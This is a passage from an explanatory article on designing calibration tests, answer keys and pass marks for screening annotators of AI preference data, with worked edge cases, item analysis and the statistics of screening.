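| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ana | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Dev | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repeating a comparison with the two responses swapped exposes an annotator who always clicks on the left, which repeating it in the same order would miss. Neither check would distinguish Ana from Dev.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An annotator may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on", and can give stable answers for months. The researchers suggest interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups answer the same items. An answer key can reveal the misunderstanding much sooner if it contains pairs on which the two readings lead to different choices.

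Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. A 30-question test is too short for this, so repeats are more useful during production. For a job of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, the researchers calculate that repeating 5% would add $250.

### Selecting people who think like the authors

A key may also admit people because they think like the people who wrote it. If the team has unusual views about humour or politeness, candidates who share those views will score higher, and the dataset will appear to confirm that the team was right.

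Coyne calls it self-defeating to screen annotators for agreement with the designers when the project is supposed to capture community standards, because the test removes the people whose disagreement the project needed to record. Coyne also considers it inconsistent to give annotators authority as representatives of the public while selecting them this way or calibrating them with worked examples. A possible exception is when the designers themselves want to follow the community's judgement. They could then choose annotators for their ability to recognise it, but the answer key would have to come from evidence about the community.

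*PluriHarms* found that judgements of harm depended on both the prompt and the person, and that models fitted to individuals predicted ratings better than models of the consensus. All its annotators were based in the United States and worked in English, so it can't show how much judgements vary between countries.

The pool of annotators may be narrow before anyone takes a test. Of the 21 annotators who answered a survey for the Reddit project, 75% were American or Filipino and about 85% had a university degree. Checks that don't use an answer key can narrow the pool further. In the PluriHarms data, the more consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, so selecting for consistency would have produced a stricter group. Demographic details did little to predict who was inconsistent, so a team could not have spotted this shift from the group's demographics.

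A sensible approach is to grade only questions that a rule decides. The test can still include contested questions, but the team records the answers without scoring them. For example, suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician, and response A makes a mild joke while response B declines. If the rubric doesn't cover political humour, neither choice should affect the annotator's score.

The team can use the recorded answers to check whether the graded questions are selecting for opinion. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates prefer the political joke, but only 10 of the 40 who pass prefer it. Knowing the rubric should have little to do with liking political jokes, so the team should review its graded questions.

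This does not fully answer the objection, because a team can make any contested question gradable by writing a rule for it. The rule "Decline to joke about politicians" settles the pair without making the matter less controversial. But a candidate who dislikes the rule can still pass by applying it. The developer's choice is then in the rubric, where people can read and dispute it, rather than hidden in the selection of staff.

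Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each one differently. A team could use an answer key to test who can spot factual errors, then ask a representative group, without a key, which responses are offensive. This costs more than collecting a single overall judgement, but it avoids using a test of accuracy to decide whose sense of offence counts.

### Building the key

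Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email in under 50 words. Response A has 48 words, and Response B has 53 but reads better. The team, which may have used a reward model to find promising pairs, gives this one to three experts. Each chooses a response and writes down a reason before seeing the others' choices. Two pick A because B is over the limit. The third, who didn't count the words, picks B because it is clearer.

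One option is to discard every pair on which the experts differ. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether AI models apply a user's remembered preferences only when appropriate, took this approach. Three annotators labelled each item without seeing any labels from the researchers, and the team kept only unanimous items. It dropped borderline cases, such as whether a distinctive formatting style suits a formal message. Discarding disputed pairs makes errors easier to interpret, but it would also remove the email pair, where the disagreement comes from a simple oversight.

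Adjudication can save such pairs. The experts compare their reasons, count the words and agree on A. Gooding and colleagues cite earlier research that found even expert judgements of summaries need meetings of this kind to be reliable. The team then records the answer and its reason in the key: "A. Rule 1: the user set a limit of 50 words, and B has 53." If the experts can't point to a fault or a rule, the pair should not be graded. Requiring a written reason also gives some protection against a senior expert who wins by insisting.

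Unanimous experts can still be wrong. On a pair with a certainty of 0.55, three careful experts will all agree about 26% of the time by chance. If a team starts with 100 such pairs and keeps only the unanimous ones, it will keep about 26, and on about nine of those the experts will have chosen the response that most careful annotators would reject. Asking for a written reason should eliminate many of these pairs, since there is often no good reason for the choice.

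Adjudication can also uncover faults in the rubric. Suppose response A still has 48 words but gives the wrong day for a meeting, while B has 53 words and the right day. The example rubric puts following instructions above truth, so the answer is A. Most experts would rightly object, because the user may miss the meeting. The team should then revise the rubric or leave the pair out, because entering B in the key without changing the rubric would penalise candidates who followed it. The Reddit team looked for such problems early. Its researchers made many comparisons themselves, hired a few annotators and discussed their disagreements before drafting instructions for the larger group.

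Some questions should have more than one accepted answer. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. A calibration set could use the same options. If both responses are correct and A is only slightly tidier, the answer key might include A and a tie but not B.

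If both A and B count as correct on a two-choice question, every annotator gets the point. On a 20-question test with four such questions, someone who guesses at random will average 12 correct answers instead of 10. The team should leave those questions out of the score.

Errors in the answer key lower even the best candidate's score. If 3 of the 30 answers in a two-choice key are wrong, an annotator who picks the better response every time scores 27, or 90%. Weaker candidates lose less, because some of their wrong answers match the errors in the key. If the errors fall at random, someone who is right 70% of the time scores 66% on average, and someone who guesses still averages 50%. The gap between the perfect annotator and the 70% annotator shrinks from 30 points to 24.

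The damage is greater when the person who wrote the key shares a bad habit with some candidates. If that person also likes fuller answers and, in the ten-pair set, marks the wrong response as correct for one of the three pairs that ask for brevity, Dev's score drops from 10 to 9 and Ana's rises from 7 to 8. With two such errors, Ana beats Dev 9 to 8.

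## Choosing the pairs: clear cases and edge cases

A pair can have a well-founded answer and still be a poor test question. If the two responses are nearly equal, careful annotators will often miss the answer. If one response is gibberish, almost everyone will get it right, including people who haven't read the rubric.

### Why certainty matters

Suppose an annotator attends to a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest, a model that Liu and colleagues use alongside their commitment parameter. If a pair has certainty p, the chance that the annotator matches the key is

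t·p + (1 − t)/2

The first term covers the pairs the annotator judges with care, and the second covers the guesses, half of which are right by luck. An annotator who always pays attention (t = 1) matches the key with probability p, and one who pays attention half the time (t = 0.5) with probability p/2 + 1/4. The difference is (p − 0.5)/2, which approaches zero as p approaches 0.5.

Suppose a team wants to fail at most 5% of fully attentive annotators and pass at most 5% of half-attentive ones. On pairs with a certainty of 0.99, the two match the key 99% and 74.5% of the time. Requiring a perfect score doesn't work. It would take 11 pairs to keep out enough half-attentive annotators, and on 11 pairs about 10% of fully attentive annotators slip at least once. So the team has to allow one miss. Someone who matches the key with probability q then passes a test of n pairs with probability

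qⁿ + n(1 − q)qⁿ⁻¹

With 17 pairs, the attentive annotator has a 98.8% chance of passing and the half-attentive one has a 4.6% chance. With 16 pairs, the half-attentive annotator's chance rises to 5.8%, so 17 is the minimum.

On pairs with a certainty of 0.70, the match rates are 70% and 60%, and the test has to be long enough for the normal curve to be a good approximation. The average scores on n pairs are 0.1n apart. The standard deviation of the score is √(nq(1 − q)), or 0.458√n for the attentive annotator and 0.490√n for the other. To keep both errors at 5%, the pass mark must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the first average and 1.645 above the second:

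0.1n = 1.645 × (0.458 + 0.490) × √n

This gives √n ≈ 15.6 and n ≈ 243, about 14 times as many pairs as at 0.99.

| Certainty | Attentive annotator matches key | Half-attentive annotator matches key | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 74.5% | 17 |
| 0.88 (the sky pair) | 88% | 69% | about 50 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 60% | about 240 |
| 0.55 | 55% | 52.5% | about 4,300 |

Tests of 240 or 4,300 pairs are too long for screening annotators, so a test of ordinary length has to use pairs whose answers are close to certain.

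### Golden questions chosen by a reward model

Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the economics of contracts. In their model, a company can check only some of an annotator's labels, and it pays a bonus if the annotator does well enough on those. They derive two criteria for the golden questions used in these checks. The answers should be highly certain, and the format should match the ordinary work so that annotators can't spot the golden questions and take care over those alone.

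Annotators in this model also adjust their effort to the number of golden questions. With more questions, the score measures effort more precisely, so an annotator can safely reduce effort to just above the pass mark. As a result, with n questions, the chance that someone working at the intended level misses the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). It would fall exponentially if effort stayed fixed. Going from 20 questions to 100 cuts the chance by a little under two thirds. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

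To find suitable pairs, the team scores both responses with a reward model and converts the scores into P, the probability that people prefer the first. The prediction's confidence is 2·|P − 1/2|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty. The team takes the pairs with the highest confidence, and human experts can then filter them. In most of the six preference datasets checked, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

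The Prolific experiment mentioned earlier used pairs from a safety dataset, and annotators had to pick the safer response. Each of the 90 annotators judged nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Half the annotators received real golden questions, to which a reward model gave a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Anyone who answered both golden questions correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

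| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The real pairs separated the annotators slightly better. On seven questions, a gap of 11.1 points is less than one question, and the two gaps differ by less than a third of a question. With 45 people in each arm, that difference could easily be due to chance.

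In one of the instructed checks, the user wanted to make an ex-partner feel bad through social media, and the added sentence told annotators to select the response that explained how. An annotator who followed the main instructions and picked the safer response would have failed. Some of the annotators who failed may therefore have been judging well, which would narrow the gap in that arm.

The experiment has two further limits as evidence about screening tests. The other seven pairs were also clear, with a reward-model probability above 0.9 for the recorded answer, so the experiment can't show whether people who passed would do well on difficult pairs. The golden questions were mixed in with those seven, so the results describe attention during a single short sitting.

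### Obvious pairs do not test judgement

The pairs on which a reward model is most confident tend to be obvious. For example, one response helps with a crime and the other declines. Such pairs screen out annotators who aren't reading, but they won't screen out Ana, who reads every word and believes that fuller answers are better, because she will get nearly all of them right.

The rubric settles an edge case, but people who judge by surface features or haven't learned the rubric tend to get it wrong. Such a pair can have high certainty even though its answer isn't obvious, because certainty describes the judgments of careful annotators, who know the rubric and apply it.

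*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether AI judges can tell which of two responses follows an instruction. It has 100 pairs adapted from existing preference data and 319 adversarial pairs, in which the wrong response often looks better.

For the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers had a weak model answer an instruction, then paired its response with a good answer to a similar instruction that asked for something different. The second response is often more polished, but it answers the wrong question. For other pairs, they asked GPT-4 to write the similar instruction or to produce a response that looked good but was unhelpful, and they wrote 46 pairs by hand. They dropped a pair as too easy if most of eight verdicts from ChatGPT-based judges were correct. They then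 checked the remaining pairs by hand and fixed or removed those without an objective answer.

Two experts independently judged a sample of 60 adversarial pairs and agreed on 57, or 95%. By the earlier formula for agreement, p² + (1 − p)², that corresponds to a certainty of about 0.97. Three reward or preference models picked the right response on 64% to 70% of the ordinary pairs but only 31% to 38% of the adversarial ones, which is worse than guessing.

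This shows the risk of choosing pairs by a reward model's confidence alone. A reward model that scores polished answers too highly could rank an adversarial pair wrongly with high confidence, and a team that trusted it would put the wrong answer in the key. The models discussed here date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, pairs on which a reward model's ranking is confident but contradicts the experts' firm judgment are good places to look for edge cases.

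LLMBar also offers some evidence that knowing the rules matters more on edge cases. When the researchers added a few general rules to GPT-4's instructions, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.8% on adversarial pairs but only from 93.5% to 95.5% on ordinary pairs, where there was less room for improvement. People may respond differently to such rules. The human judges were all authors of the paper, so nobody knows how many new annotators would misjudge these pairs.

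If many do, a test needs very few edge cases. Suppose people who know the rubric get 97% of them right, and people who don't know it get 40% right. A test with six edge cases and one miss allowed would then fail 1% of the first group and pass 4% of the second.

### Traps, and five worked edge cases

The trap in an edge case is the feature that makes the wrong response attractive. The best-known trap is length. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compares AI responses to clinical cases, the preferred responses were systematically longer but often no safer. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, lists confident wording, emojis and a conversational style as other features that may win votes. It adds that some users may not read both responses carefully. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more likely to believe claims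 worded assertively or in complex language.

However, a pair that misleads a preference model can be easy for annotators. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines how preference models respond to length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In one of its examples, the preference model chose a vague list of broad topics, while most people chose the response with specific technical details.

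The following edge cases use the example rubric, which ranks four rules: follow the instruction, be true, be safe, and be no longer than needed.

1. **"Why do we have seasons?"** Response A has three polished paragraphs about the Earth moving closer to the sun in summer. Response B is one sentence about the tilt of the Earth's axis. The answer is B, by rule 2. The trap is a long, fluent falsehood that many people already believe.
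2. **"Which household cleaners should I never mix?"** Response A says never to mix bleach with ammonia or with acids such as vinegar, because the mixtures give off toxic gas. Response B declines to discuss dangerous chemicals and suggests asking a professional. The answer is A, by rule 1. The refusal looks like the safe choice, but the user was asking how to stay safe.
3. **"I told my daughter we only use 10% of our brains. Was that right?"** Response A says yes, and praises the user for encouraging her curiosity. Response B says no, we use all of the brain, though not every part is equally active at once. The answer is B, by rule 2. The trap is flattery.
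4. **"How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?"** Response A gives three plain steps: blot, dab with cold water and a little wool detergent, blot again. Response B is a well-organised guide to getting wine out of a cotton shirt in a washing machine. The answer is A, by rule 1. The trap, borrowed from LLMBar, is a better answer to a different question.
5. **"My smoke alarm goes off whenever I cook. What can I do?"** Response A is "Take the battery out." Response B suggests using the extractor fan, and moving the alarm further from the cooker if that doesn't help. The answer is B, by rule 3. Both suggestions would stop the noise, but the first leaves the home without a working alarm. This pair catches people who have decided that the shorter response always wins.

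Small changes can spoil an edge case. If response A in the third pair praised the user and added a fact about the brain without saying whether the 10% claim is right, it would no longer contain a false sentence, but it would also fail to answer the question. Some annotators would apply rule 1 and others rule 2. If the user hadn't asked whether the claim was right, it would be unclear whether leaving a mistake uncorrected breaks any rule.

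It also helps if the two responses differ only in the fault and the trap. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a study of how people perceive AI music, found that questions pairing similar pieces distinguished strong participants from weak ones much better than questions pairing dissimilar pieces. But the task was so hard that the questions discriminated very poorly overall, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to text.

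### Edge cases and ambiguous pairs

New annotators may split evenly on an edge case because many of them don't know or don't apply the rule, and on an ambiguous pair because no rule settles the matter. Learning the rubric doesn't help with an ambiguous pair. Liu and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer in which a user asks for the history of the bed. Both responses are long, plausible accounts that run from simple platforms to modern mattresses, and the example rubric gives an annotator no good reason to choose either one.

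You can tell them apart by asking people who know the rubric. If those people independently agree and give the same reason, the pair is an edge case. The table uses invented figures to illustrate roughly how often each group might match the key.

| | People who know the rubric | Attentive people who don't | People who guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pair | 99% | 97% | 50% |
| Edge case | 97% | 40% | 50% |
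| Ambiguous pair | 55% | 55% | 50% |

A pair can also be hard because the facts take time to check. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs of long, similar responses in which the researchers had planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one response. The researchers therefore knew which response was correct, but the three annotators called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they did choose a side, they were right only about 77% of the time on average. In a calibration set, a pair like this would mostly measure whether candidates had the time and means to look things up. Fact-checking may be worth testing, but candidates would then need enough time and access to sources.

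Ambiguity also depends on how the team asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data twice, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by picking the better response and saying whether it was a little or much better. Two students judged each pair. They disagreed strongly on 13% of pairs in the preference round, for example when one called A much better and the other preferred B, and on about 10% of responses in the rating round. The overlap score between these two sets of cases was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they should have been largely the same if ambiguity came only from the pairs themselves.

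With two judges per pair, one judge's mistake is enough to make a pair look ambiguous, which would lower the overlap. The instructions were also deliberately generic, so many of the disagreements might have disappeared with a proper rubric. Either way, a team shouldn't assume that a pair from an old project is still clear, or still ambiguous, in a new one. This is a reason to give the calibration set the same format as the production work, even though candidates know they are taking a test and so the questions don't need to be hidden.

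### Item analysis on a pilot

Experts are bad at guessing which questions beginners will find hard, but a pilot can identify those questions before the team uses the test to screen annotators. The team gives the draft set to a few dozen people, including some who know the rubric and some who don't, and then examines each question separately, a process test designers call item analysis.

The team can judge a question mostly by two numbers. The proportion of annotators who answer it correctly shows how hard it is. The correlation with the rest of the score shows its discrimination, or how much better strong annotators do on it than weak ones. To calculate this, the team correlates each annotator's result on the question (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) with their score on all the other questions. The score excludes the question because it would otherwise correlate with itself.

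In the following invented pilot, 40 people take the test. For each question, the team splits them into a top and bottom half by their score on the other questions, then calculates the correlation between answering correctly and being in the top half.

| Question | All correct | Top half | Bottom half | Correlation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish against a good answer | 98% | 100% | 95% | 0.16 | Obvious pair |
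| Why we have seasons | 60% | 85% | 35% | 0.51 | Edge case |
| The history of the bed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | Ambiguous pair |
| Wine on a wool carpet, with B in the key | 40% | 20% | 60% | −0.41 | Error in the key |

The negative correlation in the last row means that people who did well on the other questions tended to get this one "wrong", which is a good reason to check the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related method to look for labelling errors in AI benchmarks, with a panel of AI models as the test takers. A team could try this on a draft calibration set before paying for a pilot, but it would not show how hard the questions are for people, because people and models make different mistakes.

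These correlations are rough. With 40 people, a question with no discrimination will often show a correlation of 0.16 in either direction. In a set of 30 such questions, one or two would show a correlation beyond 0.3 by chance. The pilot can therefore expose a broken question but can't rank the good ones.

The correlation between getting one pair right and the score on the rest also depends on who takes the pilot. In the earlier ten-pair set, the longer response is correct in seven pairs and the shorter one in three. On one of those three, Ana is wrong, and she scores 7 on the other nine pairs. Dev is right and scores 9 on the others. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right and averages 4.5 on the others. If the pilot has equal numbers of people like Ana, Dev and the guesser, the correlation is about 0.33. Without anyone like Dev, it is about −0.44, because guessers do better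 than Ana on this pair but worse on the rest. A team that relied on the correlation would then throw out one of its best pairs.

### The item response curve

Item response theory, which test researchers developed in the 1960s, describes each question with a curve. The curve gives the probability of a correct answer for a person of any ability:

c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

Here c is the chance of getting the question right by guessing, which is 0.5 for a choice between two responses. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, which is 0.75 here. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually put the average person at about 0, with most people between −2 and 2.

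| Question | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pair (a = 2, b = −3) | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Edge case (a = 2, b = 0) | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| Blunt question (a = 0.2, b = 0) | 73% | 75% | 77% |

The edge case and the blunt question are equally difficult for the average person, so the proportion correct would barely distinguish the two items. But the gap between a weak annotator and a strong one is 38 points on the edge case and only 5 on the blunt question.

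Older models of careless annotators mostly ignored differences in difficulty between questions. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) points out that in two well-known models, an annotator's response depends on the question only through its correct label, so two questions with the same answer count as equally hard.

The curves are hard to fit, though. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted them to six datasets of crowd labels, once with the true labels and once without, and compared the two sets of estimates. Estimates of annotators' ability matched well on all but one dataset. Difficulty estimates matched less consistently, discrimination estimates matched worse on average, and the guessing parameter seemed the hardest to recover.

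Fitting curves is easier with an answer key than without the true labels, but a team screening annotators has much less data. Even with c fixed at 0.5, a 30-question set requires 60 estimates for the questions and one for each person, all from the about 1,200 answers in a pilot of 40 people. The simple proportions and correlations are safer at that size.

Another problem is that the curve can't fall below c, the score expected from guessing, even though the weakest annotators often do worse than that on edge cases. Ana gets every brevity question wrong, and the reward models in Zeng and colleagues' study scored well below 50%. A single number for ability can't describe Ana's results, because she does better than a guesser on obvious pairs and worse on edge cases. Before fitting any curve, a team should compare the results of people who know the rubric with those of people who don't.

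### Asking which rule decided

A two-choice question is easy to guess, and people can also get it right for the wrong reason. Ana gets all seven ordinary pairs in the ten-pair set right by picking the longer response, which happens to be better each time. Asking candidates which of the four rules decided the choice helps with both problems. With two responses and four rules to choose from, a guesser has a 1 in 8 chance of getting both parts right.

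Asking for the rule as well as the response shortens the test. Suppose an attentive annotator gets both right 95% of the time. By the attention formula, with 1/8 in place of 1/2 as the chance of guessing correctly, a half-attentive annotator gets both right 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 54% of the time. A test of 12 questions with two misses allowed would fail 2% of attentive annotators and pass 3.5% of half-attentive ones. Asking for the response alone took 17 questions to keep both error rates within the same 5% limit.

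The second answer also shows what the candidate misunderstood. In the sky pair, the three-paragraph response is longer than needed, but rule 1 decides. A candidate who picks the right response but names rule 4 noticed the length and may have missed the instruction.

The chance of getting both parts right is 1 in 8 only for someone who guesses both at random. If rule 1 decides a third of the pairs, a candidate who always names rule 1 and guesses the response gets both right on 1 pair in 6. Production work also may not ask for a rule, and someone could be good at choosing responses but poor at naming reasons, so it is best to record the response and rule scores separately. If experts choose the same response but name different rules, the key should accept either rule or the team should rewrite the pair.

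### A set of 30 pairs

The table shows one possible mix of pairs for the example rubric. A pair is clear if over 90% of people new to the rubric answer it correctly in the pilot, moderate if 60% to 90% do, and hard if under 60% do. On every pair, at least 95% of people who know the rubric should match the key.

| Deciding rule | Trap | Clear | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow the instruction | None | 2 | | |
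| | Extra material the user ruled out | | 2 | 1 |
| | Good answer to a different question | | 1 | 2 |
| | Needless refusal | | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Be true | None | 2 | | |
| | Long, fluent falsehood | | 1 | 2 |
| | Flattery | | 1 | 1 |
| | Confident tone or jargon | | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Be safe | None | 2 | | |
| | Quick but dangerous fix | | 1 | 1 |
| | Harmful advice in a caring tone | | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Be no longer than needed | None | 2 | | |
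| | True but unnecessary detail | | 1 | 1 |
| | Headings and lists that add nothing | | 1 | |
| **Total** | | **8** | **11** | **11** |

Rule 1 decides ten pairs, rule 2 nine, rule 3 six and rule 4 five. The higher rules get more pairs because annotators reach them first, but a team should adjust the split to its own work. If most production pairs are about medicine, for instance, truth and safety should decide more of the test pairs.

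The eight clear pairs mainly help interpret a low score. Someone who misses several of them probably isn't reading, while someone who gets all eight right but fails the edge cases is reading but hasn't learned the rubric. On their own, the clear pairs would be a weak filter, since 35% of half-attentive annotators would pass with one miss allowed. The whole set catches many more of these annotators because they also guess on half of the other 22 pairs.

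Annotators should not be able to score well by following a simple habit. The shorter response must be correct in 11 of the 30 pairs: the three with extra material, the three long falsehoods and the five that depend on rule 4. The longer response should therefore be correct in 15 of the remaining 19. Ana would then score 15 out of 30 by always choosing the longer response, compared with 7 out of 10 on the earlier set. Someone who always chose the shorter response would also score 15, as would someone who always clicked on the left, if half of the correct responses are on that side.

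## How many questions to ask and where to set the pass mark

Someone who always picks the longer response scores 15 on the 30-pair set and will fall below any sensible pass mark. Candidates who score 22 or 25 are harder to judge because 30 pairs is a small sample. On another 30 pairs of the same kind, they might easily have scored two points higher or lower.

### The margin of error

Suppose a candidate's true accuracy is 80%, meaning they would match the key on 80% of all pairs like those in the test. If every question is an independent draw with an 80% chance of success, the share of right answers on n questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/n). For 30 questions, that is 7.3 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true accuracy, which here is 1.96 × 7.3, or 14 points.

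| Questions | Standard deviation | 95% margin | Usual range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 25 points | 55% to 100% |
| 30 | 7.3 points | 14 points | 66% to 94% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 8 points | 72% to 88% |

Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

In practice, the team knows an annotator's score and has to estimate their accuracy from it. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2013) compares a crowd worker who got one of three tasks wrong with another who got ten of thirty wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is one third for both, but firing the first would be rash. For short tests, the paper uses the Wilson interval, a more careful version of the margin above. At the 95% level, it puts the first worker's error rate between 6% and 79%, and the second's between 19% and 51%.

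The simple margin of error fails on a perfect score, where it comes out as zero. The Wilson interval for 10 right out of 10 runs from 72% to 100%. For 8 out of 10 it runs from 49% to 94%, so on a two-choice test that score does not quite rule out random guessing.

### What two published bars let through

A candidate's chance of passing is the sum of the chances of every passing score. With 23 of 30 required and a true accuracy of p, it is

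P(pass) = Σ C(30, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 23 to 30

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to get k questions right out of 30. OpenAI's 75% bar for PRM800K comes to 23 of 30 if it counted whole solutions, and Meta's bar in *Llama 2* (2023) was 27 of 31. The table adds two bars for shorter tests.

| Pass mark | True accuracy 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 68% | 93% |
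| 9 of 10 | 1% | 15% | 38% | 74% |
| 23 of 30 | 0.3% | 28% | 76% | 99% |
| 27 of 31 | under 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 81% |

All four pass marks reject nearly everyone who guesses. The 23-of-30 rule passes almost every candidate with 90% accuracy, but also more than a quarter of those with 70% accuracy. The 27-of-31 rule rejects nearly all of the 70% group, but also about one in five of the 90% group.

On a 10-question test, a single question makes a large difference to the result. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which studies AI judges, admitted people to its own preference labelling if they scored more than 80% on ten examples, which means at least 9. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, required at least 8 out of 10 from its expert annotators but gives the pass mark for its crowd workers as more than 8. One of the two may be a typo. Of the 33 crowd workers, 24 passed. If they were all equally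 accurate, that pass rate would suggest an accuracy of about 82% with a pass mark of 8, or about 90% with a pass mark of 9.

Allowing second attempts also makes the test easier to pass. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like AI responses sound in 47 languages, sent annotators who scored below 80% for retraining. If a team let such people try again on fresh questions, and the retraining had taught them nothing, a candidate with 70% accuracy would have a 48% chance of passing the 23-of-30 test within two attempts, up from 28% with one. Retraining may help, but a pass at the second attempt is still weaker evidence than a pass at the first.

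All these figures are correct only if each answer is independent of the others, but someone who misunderstands rule 4 will tend to miss every pair that depends on it. As an extreme case, suppose the 30 questions fall into ten groups of three, and a candidate gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The test then has only ten independent results, so its margin of error is 25 points instead of 14, and a candidate with 70% accuracy passes 38% of the time.

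Differences in difficulty between questions matter less. If a candidate has a 97% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 63% chance on the other half, the average is still 80%, and the score varies slightly less than the formula predicts. Joglekar and colleagues found large differences in difficulty in three real datasets. Workers all gave the same answer on some tasks and split 52 to 48 on others, and everyone made more errors on the hard ones. The researchers calculated 95% intervals from disagreements between workers, without using an answer key, and these still covered the observed error rates about as often as they should have.

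### Who is applying

The share of passing candidates who are strong depends on who applied as well as on how likely a strong candidate is to pass. Suppose 100 people apply, and each has a true accuracy of either 90% or 70%.

| Strong applicants | Pass mark | Strong who pass | Weak who pass | Strong share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 23 of 30 | 50 | 14 | 78% |
| 20 of 100 | 23 of 30 | 20 | 23 | 47% |
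| 50 of 100 | 27 of 31 | 40 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 of 100 | 27 of 31 | 16 | 2 | 89% |

With the same test and pass mark, the share of passing applicants who are strong falls from 78% to 47% when strong applicants make up a fifth of the pool instead of half. So a team that moves from a vetted vendor to an open marketplace and keeps its old pass mark may end up with a much worse workforce.

The pass rate gives a rough estimate of how many applicants are strong. Under the 23-of-30 rule, 99% of strong and 28% of weak applicants pass, so if half of all applicants pass, about 31% of all applicants are strong. Real applicants don't fall into two types, and a pass rate from 30 people is uncertain, but a sudden rise or fall after a change of recruiter is worth investigating.

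*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, selected annotators by rank instead of setting a pass mark. It tested them on 25 preference questions on which most of its authors agreed, and kept the 16 annotators whose answers best matched the authors'. Ranking fills the available places, but the standard depends entirely on the other applicants, and it favours luck. If 100 people who all have 80% accuracy take a 25-question test, the best 16 will typically score 88% or more, but their later work will be no better than that of the other 84.

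### What mistakes cost

A pass mark balances two mistakes, admitting someone who shouldn't work and rejecting someone who should. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, give a simple way to start. Let a right label be worth 1 and a wrong one cost c. An annotator with accuracy a then contributes a − c(1 − a) per label on average, and breaks even when

c = a/(1 − a)

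If one wrong label cancels the benefit of three right ones, the break-even accuracy is 75%. If it cancels the benefit of six, the break-even accuracy is about 86%. A team that requires 95% is assuming that one wrong label cancels the benefit of 19 right ones.

Few teams seem to set the pass mark by weighing the harm of wrong answers against the value of right ones. Bragg and colleagues looked at three projects that used crowd workers for the same task, finding relations between things named in a text. The projects dropped workers below 67%, 80% and 85% accuracy, which would make sense if a wrong answer did 2, 4 and nearly 6 times as much harm, respectively, as a right answer did good. The projects' needs may have differed that much, but Bragg and colleagues think requesters usually choose such settings by gut instinct.

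The team can't use the break-even accuracy directly as the pass mark, because a candidate's score only estimates their accuracy. If a wrong label does 3 times as much harm as a correct label does good, a strong annotator (90% accurate) contributes 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 per label, and a weak one (70% accurate) contributes 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. Rejecting a strong candidate then loses three times as much as admitting a weak one, so the team should admit anyone whose chance of being strong is above 25%. If a wrong label does 6 times as much harm, the contributions are 0.3 and −1.1, and the chance of being strong has to be above 79%.

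To find the score that reaches this chance, the team multiplies the odds before the test by how much more likely the score is for a strong candidate than for a weak one. For k right out of 30, that ratio is (0.9/0.7)ᵏ × (0.1/0.3)³⁰⁻ᵏ. The lowest scores worth admitting are:

| | Half the applicants strong | A fifth strong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label costs 3 | 24 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Wrong label costs 6 | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

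At a cost of 1, even the weak group's labels are worth having, and the team could admit both groups without a test.

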